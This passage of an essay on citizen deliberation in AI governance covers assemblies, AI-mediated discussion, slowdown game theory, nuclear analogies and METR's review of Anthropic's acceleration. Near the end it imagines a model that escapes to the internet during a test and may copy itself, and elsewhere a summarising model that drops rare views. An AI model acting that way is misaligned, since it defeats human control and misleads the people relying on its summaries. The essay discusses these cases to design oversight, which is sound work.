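A sponsor can avoid some of these arguments by saying in advance what it will do with the results. Engelhorn's €25 million was in a legally binding trust, so the assembly's decisions about the money had to take effect. The assembly's ideas about taxation had no such guarantee, and Austria still had no wealth or inheritance tax when Disslbacher and colleagues published their results.

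## Public deliberation on AI

The Austrian assembly controlled €25 million, but most public exercises on AI have produced only advice. AI companies paid for several of the earliest ones and asked mainly how a chatbot should behave. The question of how much danger from AI the public would accept has received far less attention.

### The first experiments

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, advised OpenAI on one of these exercises. She describes it and similar efforts by Anthropic and Meta in her August 2026 essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. A fourth early exercise came from a government.

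| Sponsor | Who took part | What they considered | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, which tried out ways of consulting the public | Rules for how AI should behave | OpenAI set up a team to work on public input |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot | Anthropic added one principle to its own list |
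| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people in several countries each time | How open chatbots should be with users, how to respect different cultures, how long to keep data | Meta received advice it didn't have to follow |
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 residents chosen by lot | The place of AI in the European Union | The panel sent its views to politicians |

The Anthropic exercise had the clearest effect on a model. Participants wrote short statements and voted on each other's. Software then grouped voters with similar opinions and searched for statements that every group supported. It scored each statement roughly by multiplying the shares of each group that agreed with it.

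Suppose two groups are the same size. A statement with 90% support in one and 40% in the other scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A statement with 65% support in both has the same total support but scores about 0.42, so it ranks higher. The method is good for finding common ground, but a demand to stop building more powerful AI might get 90% support in one group and 10% in the other. It would then score only 0.09, and the method would drop it.

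Anthropic trained one experimental model on the public's principles and another on its own, and the first was less biased in some areas. It later added one of the public's principles, about being accessible to people with disabilities, to the constitution that sets out how its Claude models should behave. However, a small internal team wrote the new constitution published in January 2026, with help from Claude and a few outside experts.

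Landemore thinks OpenAI's programme fell far short of what the company's reach could support. In 2025 OpenAI did ask about 1,000 people around the world to judge possible chatbot answers, and it changed some of its published rules where participants disagreed with them. Meta's forums seem to have had less effect. Alice Siu, who helps run the Stanford laboratory that organised them, still complained in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that small groups write the rules for AI behind closed doors, and her example was Meta.

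The Belgian panel met over three weekends between February and April 2024. The timing was bad, because the European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in March, before the panel had finished.

Taiwan consulted the public on a decision it was about to make. In 2024 fraudsters were running online adverts with deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, recalls that officials sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers asking what to do, then chose 447 people who resembled the population. They talked at tables of ten, and each had to convince the other nine before an idea could go further. A few months later Taiwan's parliament passed a law that requires large platforms to verify their advertisers, though it might well have acted without the consultation, since hardly anyone defends fraud.

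### Local panels and a United Nations forum

Before an AI summit in Paris in early 2025, several groups proposed a global citizens' assembly on AI. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, argued for local and regional discussions instead. American organisers have since held some of these discussions. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* lists exercises in Utah, California and Snohomish County, Washington.

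In Snohomish County, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. They considered bias, accuracy and the environmental effects of data centres, as well as how AI could make county services more efficient. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they spent more than 1,000 hours in total and approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. A county can act on such advice directly because it decides which software its staff use, but it has no power over which models OpenAI trains.

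The European Union has more power over AI companies, but a recent panel there was about strengthening democracy, and AI was one of several topics, along with others such as social media, inequality and preparing for crises. About 150 people from all 27 member states met for three sessions over three months and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. The Commission said the proposals would inform its work, but nobody can check whether they do.

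Governments met in Geneva in July 2026 for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Finlay (2026) explained the week before, in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, that a UN scientific panel of 40 researchers supplies the evidence and the Dialogue is supposed to turn it into direction for policymakers. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. These people and organisations chose to write in, so their rankings are no better guide to public opinion than the "GM Nation?" questionnaires.

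The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to bring ordinary people into these talks through community assemblies and a global deliberation. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and about 30 other organisations. The campaign published a white paper in July, around the time of the Geneva meeting, and at the end of the month recommended practical steps for including citizens in the next Dialogue. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit to help communities run their own assemblies.

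Connected by Data, the British group that runs the campaign for now, had already described several ways to organise a global deliberation. In one, local groups hold their own discussions, a global report brings the results together, and the groups press for changes at home. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes another, in which an expert body pays existing assemblies to take up questions about AI. It might, for example, ask a permanent assembly on climate change to consider how much energy AI uses. Using existing assemblies would save the time and money needed to recruit a new panel.

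However, citizens would only be advising the Dialogue, which itself gives advice rather than making binding decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* argued in March 2025 that organisers had experimented a lot with public deliberation on AI but rarely had a strategy to match the power of the states and companies in the AI race. Local groups that use the global report to press their own governments may therefore achieve more than the delegates who present it.

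### Using AI to run the discussion

Most people can't join an assembly. Landemore puts the limit for real deliberation somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred people, after which the rest have to leave it to others. In her August essay she proposed using AI to include many more, in three stages:

1. Within months, AI companies would use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. Language models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution for AI.
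2. People would then discuss and correct the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators.
3. If there is time, local and national assemblies would consider it, some alongside referendums, and a global citizens' assembly would approve, amend or replace it.

Companies can already do a version of the first stage. In one week in 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes for AI. But this was closer to a large survey than to deliberation, because the users never heard each other's reasons.

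A language model can also mediate within a small group. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested the Habermas Machine, a system named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a political question. One model drafts several statements that the group might agree on, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions in a simulated election to choose a draft. The members then criticise the draft, and the first model revises it.

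A compromise can win the election even if it is hardly anyone's first choice. For example, the model might predict that, of five people ranking drafts A, B and C, two would rank them A, B, C, two would rank them C, B, A, and one would rank them B, A, C. Only one person likes B best, but three of the five prefer it to A and three prefer it to C, so B wins.

More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points. These gains are modest, since choosing at random would give 50%, and the mediators were other participants rather than professionals. The results also reflect what people thought of the statements, not whether the policies they agreed on were good.

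Organisers have also begun to try using AI to lead discussions. At a forum in Taiwan, AI agents, one with a voice modelled on Tang's, led a group of citizens in a discussion of mobile phones in schools, according to UDN's *韓國瑜：嘗試在民主治理中導入AI 開啟更多可能性*.

Phones in schools are a fairly safe subject for an AI chair, but when the subject is AI itself, the company that built the model has an interest in the result. Landemore acknowledges part of this problem, citing an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's, and some models' answers were more secular or individualist than those of any society. A summary by such a model could make the world's opinions look more alike than they are.

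The summarising model could also leave something out. Suppose 2% of a million comments demand that companies stop training more powerful models. The summarising model might drop the demand because it is rare, or because its training led it to treat the idea as extreme, and someone who reads only the summary would never know. Landemore suggests having several models argue with each other, which would leave a record of the positions they considered, though she accepts that a few companies would still control them all.

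An easier check is to have people read a random sample of the comments. A sample of 200 would have a 98% chance of including at least one of these demands. But reading a sample would not correct a biased question or include people who refuse to use a chatbot, some of whom have the strongest objections to AI.

Some organisers go further and have AI systems imitate the public. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise this in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* for replacing real participation with simulated voices. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI.

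### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In September 2026, Landemore and Tang proposed a citizens' assembly with a more specific purpose. Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development 11 days earlier, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI had agreed with him. Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that this agreement is not enough, because the race among American companies is part of a larger race between the United States and China. The companies' main argument against binding rules is that China would win if they slowed down, and each country fears that the other would take advantage of any restraint. If the two governments ended their race, the companies would lose their best excuse for opposing binding rules.

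They compare both races to a "stag hunt", a game theory problem that goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. The hunters all prefer the stag and go after hares only if they doubt that the others will stay.

Suppose a government values the possible results like this, with higher numbers being better:

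| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

If a government thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* to it and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Slowing down is the better choice only if *p* is more than two-thirds. A government that puts the chance at 50% will race, even though it would prefer that both slowed down. If something raises its estimate to 80%, it should slow down without being forced to.

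Promises to slow down are harder to rely on when more companies are involved. A company might think each of five rivals is 90% likely to keep such a promise. If the rivals decide independently, the chance that all five keep it is only 59%.

Landemore and Tang therefore want an "assurance mechanism", which requires a way to verify what each side is doing and a witness that all sides trust. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to address verification by promising to let outside evaluators into their companies. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds the evaluators use, so a rival company has little reason to trust their conclusions, and a rival government has even less. Landemore and Tang think a citizens' assembly could be more credible if it represented the diversity of humanity and was independent of companies and governments.

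An assembly could question the evaluators and certify whether each company had kept to the agreed pace, or it could set the thresholds that the evaluators use. Lay people add little to the first task unless the evaluators show them all the evidence. They have a stronger claim to set the thresholds, because these depend partly on how much risk people are willing to bear.

On this account, a government would listen to the assembly because it wants to know what its rivals are doing. Landemore gives a further reason in her August essay, though she is writing there about her proposed constitution. She compares the constitution's force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite against those who break it. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or favourable deals on chips.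 That would worry a small country much more than the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas had previously proposed giving citizens more direct power by having a worldwide citizens' assembly replace or join the appointed members of OpenAI's board, according to Democracy Without Borders. Such an assembly could have overruled OpenAI's managers but would have had no power over other companies.

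### Would governments listen?

The argument works only if governments see the situation as a stag hunt. If the 3 in the table were a 5, leading alone would be worth more than a shared slowdown. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does and a trusted witness makes no difference.

Some officials talk as if they see it this way. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed AI executives' warnings as exaggerated, and that his adviser David Sacks told the companies they were free to slow down on their own. China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition". These were replies to Anthropic's chief executive, who also wanted to keep restricting China's access to chips, so they don't show how either government would treat a citizens' assembly. But a leader who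 thinks the danger is exaggerated needs to hear evidence of the danger before any promise about what a rival will do can matter.

Verification is another weak point. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) lists checks against secret development among the things that should be built during a slowdown. If the checks come only then, they can't persuade governments to begin slowing down, and an assembly can't assure those governments about data centres that nobody has inspected.

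It would also be hard to choose members whom both governments trust. If seats were allocated by population, an assembly of 100 people would have about 17 members from China and four from the United States. American officials might ask why only four people should speak for the country where most of the leading AI companies are based, and whether the Chinese members were free to disagree with their government. Giving the two countries equal numbers would make the assembly less representative of humanity, which is supposed to be the source of its authority.

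The assembly would also have to be quick. Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota had already called for a global assembly on AI, and made the case for random selection in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). But in August 2026 Landemore wrote that there might not be time for a global process in person, so her plan began with chatbots. The residents of Cambridge needed several months to write rules for one kind of research in one city, while OpenAI's pause in training in September 2026 lasted 11 days.

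There is also no single pace to set for all AI systems. Two days before the proposal appeared, Tang (2026), in *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, compared AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang thought that safe tools such as translation should keep speeding up and should receive the computing power meant for less understood systems. An assembly would therefore need to decide which systems to slow down, and a company will always have reasons to classify its next model as a safe tool.

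A more general objection is that supporters rely too much on randomly chosen panels. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* calls for a broader research agenda and points out that AI companies have funded work on this kind of deliberation. A company may prefer a panel that gives advice over a regulator that can fine it. Landemore and Tang's demand for independence from the companies partly addresses this concern, but the assembly still needs a source of funding.

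The proposal is more convincing as a way to choose thresholds than to settle the rivalry between two superpowers, because a regulator in one country could use an assembly's thresholds without waiting for China to agree.

### Has a panel said how much risk is acceptable?

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes a council of 100 Americans to decide how AI models should behave. Its members would study AI for three months, serve for two years and select three constitutions for models from a pool of candidates. Whether a company should build a model is a separate question. The council might choose very good rules for a chatbot without ever discussing whether a more powerful system could escape human control.

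*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post from August 2026, argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to judging how much risk a society is prepared to bear, because the question is about values and members can take their time over it. None of the exercises described above asked members to judge how much risk of an AI-caused catastrophe society is prepared to bear. They dealt with chatbots, fraud, public services or AI policy in general.

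The nearest example came in 2023, when the Collective Intelligence Project worked with OpenAI to ask about 1,000 Americans which risks from AI worried them most. It was one of four early "alignment assemblies" that Tang describes, some of which involved OpenAI or Anthropic. A company can use such a ranking to decide what to work on first, but not when to stop, because people may rank a danger first and still accept it in return for the benefits, or rank it near the bottom and still think it intolerable.

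A panel that took up the harder question would find that experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by a factor of more than 100. Without deciding who was right, members could say whether they would accept a 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% chance of a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, and what benefits would justify the risk. Their answers would give a regulator a limit to compare with each expert's estimate. If even the lowest estimates were above the limit, the experts' disagreement would no longer be a reason for the regulator to wait.

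## Which conditions for success AI meets

A citizens' panel could say how much risk from AI it would tolerate, but its answer would matter only if someone could test a company's model against that limit and block its release if it failed. Regulators had such powers in some of the nuclear and biological cases, which also depended on other conditions. A method that worked well for nuclear waste or modified genes may fail for AI if those conditions are missing.

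### Do old technologies make good guides?

Some critics think comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are misleading. Governments controlled the weapons centrally, the need for physical materials limited who could build them, and a nuclear catastrophe would be a distinct event. By contrast, AI is software with many uses, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is.

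*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, argues that a comparison can be useful even if the technologies differ. For example, it can serve as a warning. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear materials and activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, according to one account because it saw it as a way to preserve America's lead. China could reject an AI treaty for the same reason, even though uranium and software have little in common.

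This defence works better for warnings than for copying institutions. Several writers want an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors track nuclear material. Inspectors can't track software in the same way, which is useful to know, but a minister still needs to know what to build instead. People can also draw different lessons from the same period. Of the researchers Hatz discusses, Grace gives Leo Szilard's campaign for secrecy about fission some credit for making physicists think about how others might use their work. Ord points to the Soviet spies in the American bomb project and concludes that AI developers shouldn't count on secrecy to give them more time.

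*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer thinks the best model depends on how AI develops. If dangerous systems need expensive hardware that governments can track, nuclear controls offer some guidance. If AI turns out to pose little risk, private bodies could set its standards, as they do for the Internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he prefers the approach used for genetic engineering, which relied on shared norms and trusted scientific institutions.

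Vermeer uses encryption as a warning. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption for about two decades. Determined buyers got it anyway, American companies lost sales, and the weaker "export-grade" products left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023. A government that tried to stop people from copying a published AI model could repeat this mistake. More than one of Vermeer's comparisons can apply at once, since a frontier model in a guarded data centre has more in common with nuclear technology than a small, freely downloadable model does.

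Maynard and Dudley, who study innovation, write in The Conversation that early work with a wide range of people, including activists and scholars from other fields, helped nanotechnology thrive. They criticize AI policymakers for mostly consulting executives and technical experts. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) describes a clear example from 2023, when the US Senate held nine forums on AI that were closed to the press and the public.

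Maynard helped to lead the nanotechnology work that he praises, and the technology might have thrived without it. Most of the public panels on nanotechnology had little visible effect on research, so his argument is stronger for the partnerships and technical standards that companies, scientists and officials worked out together. Those took years of negotiation, which is harder when AI companies are racing to release the next model.

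### Seven conditions

It is easier to judge whether a lesson applies to AI if we name the condition that made the original method work.

| Condition | A past case that depended on it | Does AI meet it in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Britain's nuclear waste committee | Rarely, for frontier models |
| Failures that people can list | Calculations of reactor accidents | For some narrow threats |
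| Independent access to evidence | The Lewis review of the Reactor Safety Study | Partly, if the company agrees |
| An authority able to act | Cambridge's rules on recombinant DNA | Partly in the European Union, much less in the United States |
| An identifiable affected community | Swedish votes on nuclear waste | For data centres, but not for models |
| Information that is safe to share | The Asilomar conference, with journalists present | Partly |
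| Rivals who will also wait | The 1974 moratorium on some DNA experiments | No |

### Thirty-two months is eight doublings

The British waste committee worked from November 2003 to July 2006, or 32 months. It could afford to, because the waste hardly changed in that time. AI changes much faster. METR measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long the same tasks take people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that length doubled every four months on METR's original chart. At that rate, an inquiry as long as the waste committee's would span:

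32 ÷ 4 = 8 doublings

2⁸ = 256

If models could complete one-hour tasks when the inquiry began, they could complete 256-hour tasks, more than six weeks of full-time work, when it reported. The members would be advising on systems that can carry out whole projects after hearing evidence about systems that help with small jobs.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. If the doubling time were eight months, the factor would be only 16. Models also do worse on work that requires judgement than on coding, where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the charts suggest. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant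 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A model that can work for 256 times as long also isn't necessarily 256 times as dangerous. But even a 16-fold change would make much of an inquiry's evidence out of date.

Because the growth is exponential, shortening an inquiry helps a lot. A four-month inquiry spans a single doubling. A standing panel could work this quickly, since its members would already know the basics and organisers wouldn't have to recruit anyone first. But members who meet the same officials and company staff for years may come to think like them. Replacing some members each year would reduce this risk, though the panel would lose some experience.

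Another remedy is to agree on rules in advance. A panel could decide now that a developer must stop and get an outside check if its model does certain things, however soon that happens. But people can disagree about whether it has happened, as with Anthropic's threshold for a doubling in the speed of AI progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold.

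Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed an early-warning threshold. So anyone who writes such a rule should also say who measures, which index they use, and what happens if the result is inconclusive.

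### Listing what can go wrong

Reactor analysts could list most of the important ways a plant might fail. Vermeer notes that people who discussed nuclear war also had detailed scenarios, whereas scenarios for AI catastrophes are less rigorous and harder to turn into policy. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, are more optimistic. They think better catalogues of AI risks will help developers borrow the nuclear industry's "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They compare AI with nuclear power stations rather than weapons, which answers some of the critics' objections.

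Research on the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan shows that listing dangers isn't enough, because people can fail to act on a danger they know about. Before the accident, Japanese nuclear governance encouraged what researchers called "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, even though the industry followed formal procedures.

The most practical remedy is incident reporting, which has made nuclear power and aviation safer. Companies would report accidents and near misses to an outside body, so that when one developer met an unexpected problem, every developer could add it to its list of risks. Hatz describes a proposal by Ortega that developers decide beforehand which events they must report. However, reporting works only for failures that people notice and survive, and it will come too late if the first serious case of a failure is a catastrophe.

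### Who gets to see the evidence?

Harold Lewis and his colleagues found the worst errors in the Reactor Safety Study because they could examine its calculations. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw data about training and computing power, saw results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

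In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. The test data suggested that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. An outsider who had talked to staff but had no access to this data could have got a very different impression.

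The public saw much less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

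Publishing everything could help others go faster and make the race worse, which is a serious reason for secrecy. But readers can't tell whether a redaction protects the public or only the company. At Asilomar, journalists could listen to almost everything, partly because the organisers had kept biological weapons off the agenda. A public discussion of AI can't leave out dangerous uses so easily, because they are among the main things people need to discuss.

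The best compromise is for a few vetted reviewers to see everything and publish their conclusions. Some researchers in Hatz's review suggest that private auditors inspect a company's management and security while a public body runs the most important safety tests. Everyone else would still have to trust much of what the reviewers report without being able to check it.

They would have more reason to do so if reviewers didn't need the company's permission. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but that companies have given it access and free use of their models. An evaluator in this position has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. METR can still be critical, and in May it concluded that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Evaluators with a legal right of access wouldn't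 need permission, but a government would have to pass the law and find inspectors who understand the evidence.

### Who can refuse?

Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took the citizens' board in Cambridge seriously because the city council could ban the universities' experiments. In the European Union, the AI Office can challenge a developer's case for safety. President Trump's administration has encouraged American companies to regulate themselves, so if METR warns that Anthropic may have crossed a threshold, no one has to respond.

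One remedy is a regulator that makes developers prove their risks are below a set limit before they proceed. Nuclear regulators already work roughly this way. Without dependable risk figures like those nuclear regulators have, an AI regulator might have to choose between accepting weak arguments and blocking almost everything.

Courts can act without a new regulator. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary safety standards have some legal force in the United States, because judges ask what a reasonable company would have done. In a 1932 case, the owners of a tugboat were held liable for not having a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly lacked one. The threat of a similar ruling could make an AI company more careful. But courts usually act only after someone has been harmed, and an AI catastrophe could cost far more than any company can pay.

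Success also depends on who has a right to be consulted. Residents can vote on a data centre, much as Swedish municipalities voted on nuclear waste. Hickok and Rotenberg report that voters supported restrictions on data centres in 46 of 47 local ballot measures in the 2026 midterm elections. However, a company that loses a vote can build in another town.

AI models affect people everywhere, so the nearest substitute for a local vote on the models themselves is a panel chosen by lot from a whole country or the whole world. The panel can tell a government which risks a cross-section of people would accept after hearing the evidence, but it can't consent on anyone else's behalf. A resident of Ignace who opposed the Canadian repository could at least vote against it, while someone who disagrees with a panel may never have had a chance to join it.

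### Will rivals wait?

Scientists complied with the 1974 moratorium on some DNA experiments, and five Soviet scientists later joined the consensus at Asilomar. Vermeer thinks this worked because a fairly small group of researchers with shared norms was discussing a narrow safety question. Agreement was harder to reach on editing human embryos, which also raised ethical questions and involved more people and money. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies despite warnings from other scientists and his own government's regulations. Some other researchers had known about his work and hadn't stopped him.

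AI looks more like the second case. In 2023 many of the people who signed a call for a pause in AI development ignored it. The Indian Express reports that in 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Dario Amodei's call to slow down, while Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed with it. Supporting a slower pace doesn't commit a company to wait. Amodei made his call while METR was finding that his company had sped up.

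The most promising remedy is an agreement that each side can check by tracking advanced computer chips, which only a few companies can make. Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, thinks inspectors could eventually verify an AI agreement about as well as they have verified nuclear ones, if governments start developing the methods now. But chips aren't radioactive, so they are easier to hide than uranium. A thief or a rival could also copy a trained model onto other machines. If dangerous models can one day run on ordinary computers, tracking specialised chips won't be enough.

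Governments also have to want the agreement. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China might need a similar shared fear of AI before they agree to wait, and nobody knows whether they will develop one before a disaster.

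### Dividing the work

No one group can meet all of these conditions. Citizens need time and can't see every secret, while specialists can work quickly on sensitive evidence but have no special right to decide how much risk other people should bear. One possible division of labour has four steps:

1. Citizens state their values and how much risk they would tolerate.
2. When something goes wrong, specialists find out what happened.
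3. Officials respond within emergency limits that citizens helped to set beforehand.
4. Citizens review whether everyone acted properly.

Suppose a panel agrees that a regulator can stop work on a model for up to 30 days in an emergency but needs a court's approval for longer. Months later, a model reaches the internet without permission during a test. Engineers find the flaw and check whether the model has copied itself, and the regulator orders a 20-day halt. Afterwards, the panel asks why the company took four days to report the escape.

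This plan doesn't require 50 lay people to read computer logs overnight, and it prevents officials from inventing new powers for themselves in a panic. It also gives citizens a second chance to influence events, whereas many of the panels described earlier disbanded as soon as they delivered their advice.

### Where facts and values mix

The plan assumes that people can tell a question about values from a technical one. Earlier cases suggest that this is often difficult. The specialists who advised Britain's waste committee had to score how far each option would burden future generations, and their scores depended partly on what they counted as a burden. Coal mining appeared to become safer or more dangerous depending on whether analysts counted deaths per ton of coal or per miner. In the example above, an engineer who describes the model's escape as a minor configuration error is also judging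 how worried the public should be.

Lay people also know technical facts that specialists don't, as the sheep farmers in Cumbria did. In an AI incident, hospital staff might be the first to notice that a faulty model was giving patients dangerous advice. If investigators asked the staff only about their values, they would miss useful evidence.

Even the choice of which risks to discuss depends partly on values. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts from three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, the investor Marc Andreessen thinks the real danger is too little technology, and the Distributed AI Research Institute focuses on harm to marginalised communities. The comparison uses only one text from each camp, so it can't show what all their supporters believe. But a panel briefed by only one camp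 would probably absorb some of that camp's values along with its facts, and might set a different limit as a result.

People's views can also change as they learn, which happened in the closed groups of "GM Nation?". After an accident, citizens may want a different limit from the one they set before it. They should therefore review the limit regularly and record their reasons, which would help officials deal with an unforeseen emergency.

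The division can still be useful if nobody treats it as a strict boundary. Specialists could list the choices in their diagnosis that the evidence didn't settle, such as whether to count a near miss as a serious incident. Citizens could then question those choices without redoing the whole investigation. Specialists could also tell a panel if they had no reliable way to measure whether a company had broken one of its rules.

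The final review is the hardest step to carry out, because the company under review usually holds the evidence. If a panel had judged Anthropic's acceleration in November 2026 from the published report, it would have had to take METR's word for most of the important findings. It could have questioned METR's reasoning, but it couldn't have checked that reasoning against the hidden data.
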